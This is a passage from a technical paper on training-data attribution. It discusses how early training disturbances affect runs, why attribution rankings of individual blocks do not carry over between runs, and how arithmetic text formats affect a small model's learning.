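| Arithmetic window, 86 million parameters, Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0.02 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
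| Arithmetic window, 86 million parameters, Lee and colleagues | 200 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Arithmetic window, 86 million parameters, Lee and colleagues | 400 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The fine-tuning run took more updates than the second arithmetic window, but its parameters could move only about a sixtieth as far. Four rows from two kinds of model are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the linearization argument and help explain why attribution looks so much easier for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

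The effect of a disturbance also depends on when in training it occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early disturbance of size $10^{-7}$ can leave two runs with a substantial loss barrier between them, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their final parameters. Leaving out an example usually disturbs the parameters far more, for example by 0.0016 with SGD, a learning rate of 0.1, minibatches of 64 and a gradient of length 1.

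These findings support the advice to start attribution from a partly trained model. The ResNet-9 results fit them less well, because those scores covered the sensitive early period and still predicted retraining well. The network's smooth activation and pooling functions may be the reason. Early sensitivity also doesn't fully explain the overflow, because the running gradient had already grown enormously before the replay reached the early part of the run.

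### Why block rankings do not carry over

Even where MAGIC is accurate, its ranking of individual texts may hold for only one run. Lee and colleagues' correlations of at most 0.09 come from four windows with the same blocks, which differed only in minibatch size, optimizer or the constant in Adam's denominator. Rankings from different seeds correlated no better, at 0.00 to 0.08, and their top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Within one window, the rankings for eight test problems correlated at 0.08 to 0.42. A block's score therefore depended more on the run than on which of these problems was the query.

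An example's effect depends on the parameters when it is used and on every later SGD or Adam update, and both differ between runs. The same block can push the model towards a correct answer in one run and away from it in another. Poor estimation cannot be the main reason for the low correlations, because the scores predicted the effects of removals well within their own windows. Most settings used a single seed, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but all are close to zero.

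A claim such as "this document taught the model to multiply" can therefore be true for one model without holding in general. Supporting the general claim requires scores from many runs. Offline selection has the same problem, because it uses one run's scores to choose data for the next.

Patterns across kinds of text were much more stable. The arithmetic half of the data came in four formats, each about an eighth of the total. Worked examples showed a calculation step by step in the test's format, and primitive facts gave single results such as 88 × 2 = 176. In the window where the model first solved some problems, worked examples appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks 2.6 times as often as their share of the data would suggest, and among the most harmful 5% 2.4 times as often. For primitive facts, both figures were about 2.1. Web text appeared in each group at less than a fifth of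 its expected rate. The patterns were similar across seeds, optimizers and both model sizes.

Averaging explains the contrast. A window contains 25,600 blocks, about 3,200 of them worked examples, so the chance effects of a single run largely cancel. The remaining signal measures how strongly a kind of text tends to move the loss in either direction, but does not show whether the text helps overall. The pattern also weakened once the model could solve most of the problems, when web text rose to about 0.8 times its expected rate.

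The deletion experiment described earlier does measure overall benefit, with three seeds for each kind of text. Accuracy was 148 problems out of 200 after a random deletion, compared with 126 without primitive facts, 139 without code and 144 without verbal descriptions, and it collapsed without worked examples. The four formats ranked in the same order as they did by sensitivity. With only four formats, chance alone would produce that order once in 24 times, although the smaller model showed it too. Deleting a quarter of the web text raised accuracy to 163, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, so the gain does not show that web text was harmful.
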